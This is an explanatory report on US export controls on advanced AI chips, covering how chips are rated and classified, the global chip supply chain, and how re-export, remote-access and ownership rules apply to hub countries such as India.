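# Export controls on AI chips and the role of hub countries such as India

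## AI chips, re-exports and the two kinds of hub

Export controls on AI chips are United States rules about who may buy the processors that train and run advanced artificial intelligence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. The rules began in October 2022 as restrictions on sales to China. They have since spread to countries that are not targets themselves but import, assemble, resell or host a lot of the hardware, because buyers barred from getting the chips at home can try to obtain them, or use them, elsewhere. India is one of the countries where buyers could do either.

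### What the chips do

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple multiplications and additions at once. These operations make up nearly all the computation in a neural network, both when it learns from data (training) and when it later answers users (inference). The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units (GPUs) from the American company Nvidia. Its H100, released in 2022, has become a common unit for measuring computing power. For example, *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, gives the resources of the big AI developers in H100 equivalents.

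In this report, an advanced AI chip is one powerful enough to fall under the export controls. The main measure in the US rules is total processing performance (TPP), which is the chip's operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is roughly 15,800. It is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. The rules multiply by bit length so that a chip's rating doesn't depend on which precision its maker quotes.

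A single chip is far too slow to train a leading AI model. Developers measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations in it, and the largest run that Epoch AI lists, for Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶, though strong models can need fewer. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), put most of the Claude models that the company released that year under 10²⁶. A single H100 running at its full theoretical speed would need about 3,200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations. Meta used 16,384 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, according to Rahman in *AI training cluster sizes increased by more than 20x since 2016*. At that speed, the same number of chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten weeks, but in practice they would take longer because chips never run at full speed for a whole job.

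The chips also have to work as one machine. Developers split the training data across them, and usually the model too, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. The chips must exchange results after each step before starting the next, so a slow connection leaves thousands of expensive processors idle. A thousand chips spread across a hundred offices are therefore much less useful for training a large model than a thousand in one building on a fast network. Data centres have grown as a result. By Epoch AI's count, the largest had about 100,000 H100 equivalents in September 2024 and about 300,000 in June 2025.

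### Why the United States restricts them

The official reasons for the controls were military from the start. Announcing the first controls in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to produce weapons of mass destruction and other advanced military systems, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to commit human rights abuses. Officials specifically mentioned China's surveillance of its own citizens.

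BIS later gave more detail in its *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). According to BIS, China uses the chips in autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar, signals intelligence and jamming, and in calculations for nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. The same processor can multiply matrices for a chatbot or for a simulation of a warhead.

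By November 2026 the worry had shifted towards the AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) describes the danger that someone could train or run an advanced model that helps with weapons development, cyber-espionage, sabotage of networks, theft of algorithms or disinformation. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, which choose what a shop or social network shows its users, because the agency judges that they do not pose the same threat. The agency therefore accepts that the same hardware can be harmless in one use and dangerous in another, which makes who is using a chip, and why, nearly as important as the chip itself.

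These passages give a government's own account of its reasons, and they list kinds of use without citing a particular weapon or incident. The general link between computing power and military capability is hard to dispute, but it is more doubtful that military use is the whole motive. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in which the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy on some sales to China, referred to keeping America's "technological superiority" and made exporters certify that the sales would not delay orders from US customers, which is industrial policy as much as arms control. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), described the controls as part of a wider effort to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier models, including civilian ones.

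The law firm's reading fits the rules better, because they cover Chinese companies in general, not only the army's suppliers. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cited China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", a policy of moving technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. If a civilian buyer may have to share its technology with the armed forces, an exporter cannot rely on the buyer being civilian.

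### One server and the words for what happens to it

If a factory in Malaysia assembles a server around eight H100 chips and sells it to a firm in Mumbai, the server is still under US jurisdiction, even though neither company is American. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on commercial and dual-use goods, apply to American goods wherever they are and to many foreign goods that depend on American technology. The definitions that follow come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*.

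An export is a shipment out of the United States. If Nvidia had sent the eight chips from California to the Malaysian factory, that would have been an export. A re-export is a shipment of an item under US jurisdiction from one foreign country to another, so the sale from Malaysia to Mumbai is a re-export. A trader would say that Malaysia exported the server, and would use "re-export" only if the Mumbai firm then sent it abroad again. BIS calls both shipments re-exports. If a chip made in Taiwan reaches its customer without ever entering the United States, every cross-border shipment along the way is a re-export.

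If the Mumbai firm sells the server to a company in Chennai, the sale is an in-country transfer, which means a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The firm would also make a transfer if it kept the server but put it to a different end use.

Any of these steps may require a licence, which is permission from BIS for a transaction. Whether a transaction within BIS's jurisdiction needs one depends on the chip, the destination, the recipient and the use, so the sale to Mumbai may not need a licence where a shipment onward to Russia would. The recipient's ownership alone can create the requirement. BIS confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that a licence is needed to send advanced chips to a company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, even when the company itself is elsewhere. If the Mumbai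 firm were a Chinese subsidiary, the Malaysian seller would need a licence. Where one is required, officials may apply a "presumption of denial", under which they normally refuse, or judge each application case by case.

Diversion is the movement of a controlled item to a user, place or purpose that the rules do not allow. If the Mumbai firm told the seller that the server would stay in its own data centre, and then shipped it to Moscow without a licence, that would be diversion. Re-export is not in itself diversion. A Mumbai dealer could sell the server on to a university in Tokyo, with any licence that the sale requires, without diverting it. Under the EAR, an item that passes through one country on its way to another counts as going to the final destination. If the parties meant the server for Moscow all along, the shipment was legally a re-export from Malaysia to Russia, even if the stop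 in Mumbai makes the paperwork look better.

If the Mumbai firm keeps the server and rents it out, a customer in Shanghai can log in, upload data, train a model and download the result. This is remote access, in which a customer uses chips over a network without taking possession of them. It fits badly into laws about shipments. Wise (2026) explained in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* that BIS did not then consider cloud computing services to be exports, and that cloud companies had based their compliance on that understanding for nearly twenty years.

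The *Remote Access Security Act*, which the US House of Representatives passed in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, would regulate remote access alongside export, re-export and in-country transfer. To become law, the bill also needs the approval of the Senate and the President. BIS has meanwhile addressed remote access through the hardware, by requiring a licence for chips for data centres that rent out large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. If the Mumbai firm began renting out computing power on that scale to such a company after the server had arrived, it would need a licence for the change of use.

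### Passing the hardware on, or renting it out

The Mumbai firm's two options for its server correspond to two roles a country can play. A re-export hub is a country through which chips or servers pass on their way to buyers elsewhere. A compute-export hub keeps the chips in its own data centres and sells customers abroad access to them.

India is relevant to both kinds of hub. Firms there have re-exported servers with Nvidia chips to Russia. The national budget of February 2026 also offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday for serving customers worldwide from Indian data centres, a policy that Outlook Business' *AI Booster* (2026) described as an attempt to make the country "an export hub for cloud computing". Evidence about one kind of hub should not be treated as evidence about the other, because a country could have honest chip dealers and careless data centre operators, or the reverse.

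With a re-export, the legal question is mostly one of fact. The concepts are old, and investigators need to establish where the chips went, who sent them, whether that needed a licence and what the seller knew. With rented computing, the chips' location may be clear, but it is harder to establish who is really behind an account, where the parent company has its headquarters, how much computing power the customer gets in total and what it does with it. Customs records don't help with this, but the operator's own records might, if they are good and the operator has some reason to check them.

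The security risks differ too. Whoever takes delivery of a server can run it for years, for any purpose, with no connection to the outside world. A data centre can cut off a tenant, but a tenant who has already downloaded the finished model keeps it. Smuggled servers that arrive a few at a time still need a building, power, cooling and a fast network before they can train a large model, whereas a tenant in a big data centre gets chips that are already linked. Renting may well be the better option for a buyer who wants to train such a model and does not need to hide the work from the operator. A military laboratory with secrets to protect would presumably rather own the hardware.

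BIS has treated the two as separate problems since at least 2025, when its guidance on diversion mentioned Chinese efforts to get chips by transshipment and, alongside that, efforts to use them inside foreign data centres. Only in late 2026 did it set out to give them similar treatment. The Bureau of Industry and Security, in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), described the aim as bringing the protections on remote access closer to those on physical shipment. ("Super Intelligence", or SI, is the term that US government documents now use for artificial intelligence, under an executive order.)

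### Timeline of the controls

- 7 October 2022: BIS announces the first broad controls on advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment for China.
- 25 October 2023: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) appears, extending the controls to more chips and more countries; the headquarters test applies from 17 November.
- 15 January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set chip limits for most of the world from that May.
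- 13 May 2025: The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) abandons that rule two days before companies had to comply.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moves exports to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with conditions.
- 31 May 2026: BIS confirms that the headquarters test still applies to advanced chips worldwide.
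- 19 November 2026: BIS brings its rule on remote access into force and formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule.

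## Why few countries can build frontier-scale computing

Frontier-scale compute means enough linked chips to train a model that competes with the strongest available, and the amount needed rises every year. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would reach 1.4 million H100 equivalents in 2026, about fourteen times as many as the leading sites had two years earlier. A country that wants a comparable data centre depends on a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea for the chips, and also has to find the electricity and the money. Governments can refuse a buyer at some of these steps, while others only make building slow or expensive.

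### Making the chip

Nvidia dominates chip design. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will ship 5.9 million AI chips in 2026, equal in computing power to about 23 million H100s. Google designs its own processors, called TPUs, with the American company Broadcom. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equal to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The United States can block supply at the design step by forbidding American companies to sell their chips, and its law also covers many chips made abroad. But a buyer that can't get Nvidia's chips may still design its own, as the Chinese electronics company Huawei has done.

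A designer then needs a factory that can print the circuits. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project circuit patterns onto silicon with light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes them. It sold 48 in 2025, four more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025*. EUV machines are the best chokepoint in the chain because a single company sells them and delivers only about one a week, so a diverted machine would be hard to hide. China cannot buy them, but ASML may still sell it some older models that use deep ultraviolet light. Chinese factories print finer features with the older machines by printing a layer in several passes, which is slower and costs more.

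Most chip designers, including Nvidia, pay a contract manufacturer, called a foundry, to make their chips. In the second quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC took 72.5% of foundry revenue, Samsung of South Korea 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Those figures include simpler chips made on old production lines, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that almost all the computing power behind leading models comes from a single foundry in Taiwan. Denying access to TSMC works well, but not perfectly. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 Huawei got roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo.

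An AI chip also needs memory fast enough to keep it supplied with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, had 50% and 33% of the market in the second quarter of 2026, and the American company Micron had 18%, according to Counterpoint Research. The United States announced controls on HBM sales to China in December 2024, and they have hurt Huawei badly. But they are harder to enforce than the ban on EUV machines because HBM stacks are small and Chinese buyers had time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that these buyers bought about 13 million stacks before the controls took effect.

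Advanced packaging joins the processor and the memory on a common base with thousands of tiny wires. TSMC also leads this step, and its main packaging process, CoWoS, has a target capacity of 125,000 wafers a month (IDC, 2026). Restricting packaging is a less effective way to constrain China, because Chinese companies have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades and US controls do not explicitly cover much of the equipment for the newest methods.

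China accounts for about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), so a government that cuts off Chinese chip buyers has to consider that China could restrict rare earth supplies in return.

### Turning chips into a data centre

Server assembly, in which factories fit chips, cooling and power supplies into racks, is much less concentrated. China accounts for 18% of world trade in AI-related goods, Taiwan 12%, Hong Kong 11% and Malaysia 4%, according to figures from the insurer Allianz Trade reported in The Asset. These goods include more than servers, so the figures are only a rough guide to the spread of assembly. Mexico's growth of 62% in 2025 suggests that the work can move quickly. No single country could cut off a determined buyer at this step. If anything, assembly makes the controls harder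 to enforce, because many companies in many places handle finished servers.

The chips then need a network. Nvidia sells one with its racks of 72 chips. Each chip can send 900 gigabytes a second to others in its rack, but only about 100 to chips in other racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix system connects 384 weaker chips at about 400 gigabytes a second each, and the company plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips. Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive, although the speeds quoted for the 8,192-chip system are for what each chip can send into the network, and less may reach the receiving chip. The United States can withhold Nvidia's networking equipment, but China has made substantial progress toward not needing it.

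Getting enough electricity to one site soon enough is difficult, even for a country that generates its own and so can't have it withheld by a foreign government. AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and a single large site can take a gigawatt, about as much as a million American homes. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, modelled the finances of data centres in different countries and found that speed matters more than price. A one-year delay would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its life, or over 5% of its value, which is more than it would lose if its electricity price doubled.

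The last requirement is money. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy put 2026 spending at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies and almost $1 trillion worldwide. Few other builders can raise such sums, and many would pay more to borrow them. Lokshin (2026) calculated in a World Bank working paper, *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, that a financing cost ten percentage points higher adds about $0.29 to the cost of an hour on one GPU, roughly four times the difference in electricity costs among the twenty cheapest producing countries. Ordinary commercial caution already keeps many countries out of frontier-scale computing, though a government could also forbid its banks to lend for foreign data centres.

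### What one gigawatt takes

A leading site is now about one gigawatt, so a campus of that size shows what a country would have to obtain. Suppose the builder chooses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 racks, each of which holds 72 Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100's.

The broker Bernstein estimates that a one-gigawatt campus costs about $35 billion, or $5.9 million per rack including the rack's share of the building, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025). Those figures imply about 5,900 racks and, at 72 chips per rack, 427,000 chips. A calculation from power gives a similar answer. Epoch AI finds that a site's total power capacity is typically about 1.3 times that of its computing equipment, which leaves roughly 770 megawatts for the racks. At 120 kilowatts per rack, a figure from an anonymous compilation called *GPU Cost per kW_IT*, that is enough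 for 6,400 racks and about 460,000 chips. If the gigawatt refers to the computing equipment alone, the campus holds about 600,000 chips.

The same ambiguity partly explains why cost estimates differ. Epoch AI estimates $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing hardware, but closer to $30 billion per gigawatt of total site power. Nvidia has put the cost at $50–60 billion, which Bernstein thinks reflects later chips. For Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, the Taiwanese server maker Foxconn expects up to $47 billion, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*.

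Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million AI chips in 2025, so a campus with 430,000 to 460,000 of them would have taken about a tenth. It would take 7% or 8% of the 5.9 million expected in 2026. Its share of computing power would be lower, because Nvidia's newest chips are more powerful than the ones in this example. A chip in a GB200 rack is rated at about 2.5 H100s on 8-bit numbers, so the campus would have about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, or about 5% of Nvidia's 2026 output and a smaller share of the world's. A new builder therefore needs priority among Nvidia's customers as well as $35 billion.

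Cheap electricity reduces the cost of frontier-scale computing only slightly. In Epoch AI's cost model, a campus with a gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $8.5 billion a year, with the purchase price spread over the life of the equipment. The model assumes that the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, that cooling and other overheads add 14% to electricity use, and that electricity costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour. The annual electricity bill is therefore about $590 million, so even free electricity would cut the total by only 7%.

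### Where the compute is

According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, Malaysia, India and all other countries share the remaining 18%. These figures come from the most direct measurement of where AI chips go, Epoch AI's database of chip imports, which combines customs records with estimates of domestic production.

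A second method, counting known clusters, gives nearly the same American share. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite Epoch AI data placing almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in the United States in May 2025. The agreement is encouraging, but the cluster records covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, and they depend on what owners choose to publish. Federal Reserve staff (2026), using Epoch AI's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds and left China out of their chart of planned capacity.

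Customs records have a different weakness because smugglers falsify them. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's compute through 2025. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. Import figures also don't show whether chips stayed in the country. Malaysia imported $6.45 billion of GPUs in the first four months of 2025, according to Taiwanese data reported in TrendForce's *Malaysia's April NVIDIA GPU Imports Hit Record USD 2.74B* (2025). At Bernstein's prices, that would pay for about a third of the computing hardware in a one-gigawatt campus. Some of those GPUs may have left again, so the figure is better evidence of Malaysia's place in the trade than of its installed capacity.

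A country can host AI compute that foreign companies own. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of it is outside the United States. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes location from ownership across the whole supply chain. It links Swiss companies to nine positions in the chain but finds only one on Swiss territory, while Vietnam hosts four and Vietnamese companies hold one. An American data centre in India adds to the compute on Indian soil, but its owner decides who uses it, within the law.

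Chip quality matters as well as quantity. Lokshin cites a 2024 classification by Vili Lehdonvirta of Oxford and colleagues, which divides countries into a "Compute North", with hardware capable of training models, and a "Compute South", with chips suited only to inference. The classification is based on the chips that large cloud companies offered in each country, so it misses private clusters. It also predates most of the current construction.

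Planned data centres are a better guide to the position of the Gulf and India than the computing capacity they have now. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy rank the United States and the United Arab Emirates as the most competitive places to build, largely because big projects finish fastest there, and put India fifth. Lokshin says Malaysia, India and Brazil receive the most data-centre investment among developing economies. Google alone has committed $15 billion to India. One large project can change a country's position a lot, since a one-gigawatt campus would hold computing capacity equal to about 7% of the roughly 15 million H100 equivalents delivered worldwide by late 2025.

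### Why China makes so few chips

Huawei is China's largest designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will make 1.5 million of its Ascend processors in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. These are much weaker than Nvidia's chips, so the 2026 total would equal about 880,000 of Nvidia's H100s. This is less than 4% of Nvidia's output and less than the one-gigawatt campus would hold.

Some figures for Huawei's output count dies, the pieces of silicon inside a processor, instead of whole processors. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reported that Huawei planned to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026. Huawei's current Ascend processors have two dies each, so the plan implies up to about 800,000 processors, roughly half of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI's figure is probably the better estimate, because Epoch AI added up the memory available from each source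 and the result agrees with a later press report of what Huawei expects to ship. The part that depends on smuggled memory is very uncertain, as Epoch AI stresses.

Memory is the tightest limit. Epoch AI thinks only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors will use HBM from Chinese makers, another 750,000 will use slower, more ordinary memory, and the rest will use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled in. It expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Factory capacity is less of a problem. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, forecast in 2025 that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and that Huawei's AI chips would need 20,000 of them at most.

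SMIC's factories limit how good each chip can be. Without EUV machines, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, while TSMC fits 224 million with the process for Nvidia's Rubin chips. SMIC also gets fewer working chips from each wafer. JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with around three for similar work at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Huawei also has to share these factories with Cambricon, another Chinese designer, which aims to make half a million AI chips in 2026 and, Tom's Hardware reported, needs the same wafers and scarce memory.

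Epoch AI expects that if Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the company would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, around 1% of Nvidia's output that year. Smuggling in ten times the domestic supply of HBM, which is implausible, would raise that share to 11%. Under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12–18 million H100 equivalents in 2030.

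China is therefore unlikely to supply other countries with much computing power before about 2030 unless it diverts chips from its own AI companies, which it might do for political reasons. Huawei's 2028 output would be about 3% of Nvidia's, rather than 1%, when measured by memory bandwidth, which often matters more for running models than for training them. So a foreign customer who only wanted to run existing models would give up less by buying from Huawei than one who wanted to train new ones.

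### How much of this the controls cause

For China, the controls cause a large part of the shortage. They keep EUV machines out of SMIC's factories, foreign HBM out of Huawei's processors and Nvidia's best chips out of Chinese data centres. The obstacle is computing hardware rather than construction. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimated that a 400-megawatt data centre, excluding computing hardware, would cost about $2.4 billion to build in China and $4 billion in the United States. It named hardware as the biggest American advantage.

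Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the estimated effects of a looser policy, which lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big US cloud providers, with those of strict enforcement against smuggling, remote access and sales of Nvidia's H200. The table shows the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of all compute available to Chinese firms.

| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip output grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
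|---|---|---|---|
| Looser controls | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict controls | 12 | 17 | 5 |

On these estimates, the United States keeps a wide lead under either policy, and strict controls make the most difference if China's own chipmakers struggle. Neither row describes a world without controls, so the table doesn't show their full effect. A lack of money would hold China back even without controls. Its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Epoch AI. Beijing has also tried to do without US chips to build up its own industry, so some of China's lost compute results from its own policy rather than US controls.

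The controls explain much less elsewhere. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found no major publicly known concentration of working AI chips in Australia, Italy or South Korea. All three are American allies, and South Korean companies make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Kyrgyzstan, which Lokshin ranks as the cheapest potential producer of computing, has 5 megawatts of data-centre capacity and almost no foreign investment in data centres. He calculates that hardware accounts for about 90% of the cost of computing and sells at similar prices everywhere, so production costs differ between countries by only 12–20%. More expensive loans or a buyer's distrust of the local courts can easily cancel an advantage of that size.

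Advanced AI chips would still be scarce if the United States dropped every export restriction. TSMC's most advanced lines are full, and Nvidia, the largest buyer of high-bandwidth memory, is considering using less of it in a future chip because supplies are so short. An Indian company ordering Blackwell racks would still compete with Microsoft and Amazon for them.

In the Carnegie model, India's main problem is how long its projects take to come online. If they came online a year sooner, India would rise from fifth place to second, ahead of the United States. It would still have to import the chips, and American law would still apply to them.

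## How US export law follows a chip abroad

Nvidia designs the B200, one of its Blackwell chips, in California, and TSMC makes it in Taiwan. A B200 that a server company installs in Mumbai may never have been in the United States, but it is still under US jurisdiction. It stays under US jurisdiction when the first owner sells it, regardless of the sales contract's terms.

### The foreign direct product rule

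The legal basis is the foreign direct product rule, under which a foreign-made item falls under the EAR if particular American technology, software or equipment was used to make it. The rule has several versions for different goods and buyers. The version for advanced computing, in BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, covers an advanced chip that is the "direct product" of listed technology or software. It also covers an advanced chip made in any foreign factory where an essential piece of equipment is itself a direct product of American technology or software. Testing machines count as essential. Essential equipment can be made outside the United States, so a tool built in Singapore to an American design can be enough.

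No leading foundry can do without American chipmaking tools. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) states that production of the most advanced chips "requires U.S. technology, software, and tools". The rule works abroad largely because of this dependence. TSMC could in principle dispute Washington's right to regulate a sale between Taiwan and India, but it would risk its supply of American equipment.

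US export law can also cover a Chinese company's own chip designs. If the company used listed American software to prepare the production files for an advanced chip, those files may fall under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) when the company sends them to a foreign foundry.

Until January 2025, the rule covered a chip made in Taiwan, for example, only if the seller knew it was bound for certain groups of countries or for a company headquartered in a country under a US arms embargo. BIS's *AI Diffusion Rule* then extended coverage to chips "destined to any location worldwide". BIS formally rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026 but kept the worldwide scope, a combination that Morrison Foerster considers a major development.

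Under the older text, a chip sold from Taiwan to an ordinary Indian company could stay outside this rule until someone tried to send it on to a country such as Russia. Now the chip is under US jurisdiction from the start, so BIS can regulate what happens to it while it is in an Indian data centre. Most such chips can still go to India without a licence, but the seller has to work out whether the transaction needs one.

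Building a chip into a foreign server usually doesn't remove it from US export control. The foreign direct product rule lists computers and circuit boards as well as chips, and it covers a chip that the seller knows will go into someone else's computer. Many foreign products are exempt from the EAR because controlled American content makes up only a small part of their value, usually up to 25%. This "de minimis" exemption does little for sellers of AI servers, because the rule can cover a server whatever share of its value is American. Morrison Foerster says sellers cannot use the exemption under the new control on data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

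### Which chips count as advanced

The US control list gives each type of item a classification number. Advanced chips are in entry 3A090, and computers and boards that contain them are in 4A090. Some servers fall under other entries, for example because they encrypt data. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security added paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine entries for products in them that contain advanced chips, so a seller cannot avoid the controls by describing an AI server as encryption equipment.

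The main test is TPP, and its full formula is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate operations a chip can perform each second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third. The factor of two is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Chipmakers usually count both in their advertised speeds, so an exporter can multiply the advertised speed by the bit length. If the result differs between precisions, the highest one counts.

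The headline speed on a chip's data sheet may not be the one the export rules use. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations a second, but this is for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some numbers that are zero. The rules use the speed without that shortcut, which is half as high and gives the H100 a TPP of about 15,800.

The B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 9,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers. All three give a TPP of 36,000, about 2.3 times the H100's. The version in Nvidia's GB200 racks is a little faster and has a TPP of about 40,000. BIS adds up the TPP of all the chips in a server, so a server with eight H100s has an aggregate TPP of about 127,000 and one with eight B200s has 288,000.

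Using TPP alone would leave a loophole, because a buyer could replace one large chip with several small, efficient ones. The rules therefore also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. Only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards that area.

A chip falls under 3A090.a, the stricter category, if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density is at least 5.92. The less strict category, 3A090.b, covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a performance density from 1.6 up to 5.92. It also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density from 3.2 up to 5.92. A chip with a TPP below 4,800 falls under neither category unless its maker designed or marketed it for data centres.

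| Nvidia chip | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 36,000 | about 1,600 | about 22 | 3A090.a |
| H100 | 15,800 | 814 | 19 | 3A090.a |
| L4 | 1,900 | 294 | 6.6 | 3A090.a |
| H20 | 2,400 (just under) | 814 | 2.9 | neither |

The L4 is a small chip for running models, and it is in the strict category only because of its density. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, is just below every threshold. But BIS can also impose a licence requirement by notifying a company directly, and in April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed licences to sell the H20 to China.

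TPP also affects how officials judge an application. Since January 2026, they have reviewed applications to sell chips to China case by case, but only if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100, can qualify, but the B200 can't.

### One sale to Mumbai and a later resale

Once a seller knows an item's classification, it has to establish where the item is going, who will use it, who owns that user, and what the user will do with it. A problem on any of these points can mean the seller needs a licence. The server from the first section, assembled in Malaysia with eight H100s and sold to a firm in Mumbai, shows how these checks apply together.

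Since 19 November 2026, sending the chips to Malaysia has required a licence unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, in which case the exporter must report the shipment. Shipments to a Malaysian factory may still not need a licence, because BIS has kept an exception for manufacturing. As BIS described it in the 2025 rule, the exception covers private companies that develop, produce or store advanced computing equipment, if neither they nor their ultimate parents are based in an embargoed country. The chips must also come from a designer that BIS trusts, such as Nvidia.

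The finished server then goes to India, which is not among the destinations that require a licence for these chips. The Malaysian seller still has to check the buyer. The sale will probably need a licence if the Mumbai firm is a subsidiary of a Chinese group or is on the Entity List, the US list of foreign companies and people that face special licence requirements. If the firm is an independent Indian company, the seller must still consider how the server will be used. The sale needs a licence if the seller knows, for example, that the server will help to make nuclear or chemical weapons, or will go into a data centre that rents a lot of computing power to Chinese companies.

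The EAR defines "knowledge" broadly to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a seller has deliberately avoided finding out. So a Malaysian dealer who receives an order from a new company with no website and no data centre can't rely on the buyer's assurance alone.

Suppose that the sale needs no licence and the Mumbai firm uses the server for two years before selling it. The first sale's legality does not make the resale legal, so the Mumbai firm must now make the checks itself, even if it has never dealt with an American company. It could sell the server to an Indian-owned hospital in Chennai for medical research without a licence, but it would need one to sell to the Chennai subsidiary of a Chinese electronics company, even though the server would never leave India. A sale to a buyer in Kuala Lumpur would fall under the new requirement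 for Malaysia, and a sale to a buyer in Moscow would fall under the much older controls on Russia.

Ownership is the hardest of these facts to check, and BIS treats it differently across its rules. In September 2025 it extended the restrictions on listed companies to many of their unlisted affiliates, generally those at least half owned by a listed company. It suspended the change that November, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. The suspension matters less for advanced chips, because a Chinese company's subsidiaries need a licence anyway under the headquarters test. It matters more for subsidiaries of listed companies headquartered elsewhere, such as in Turkey or the United Arab Emirates.

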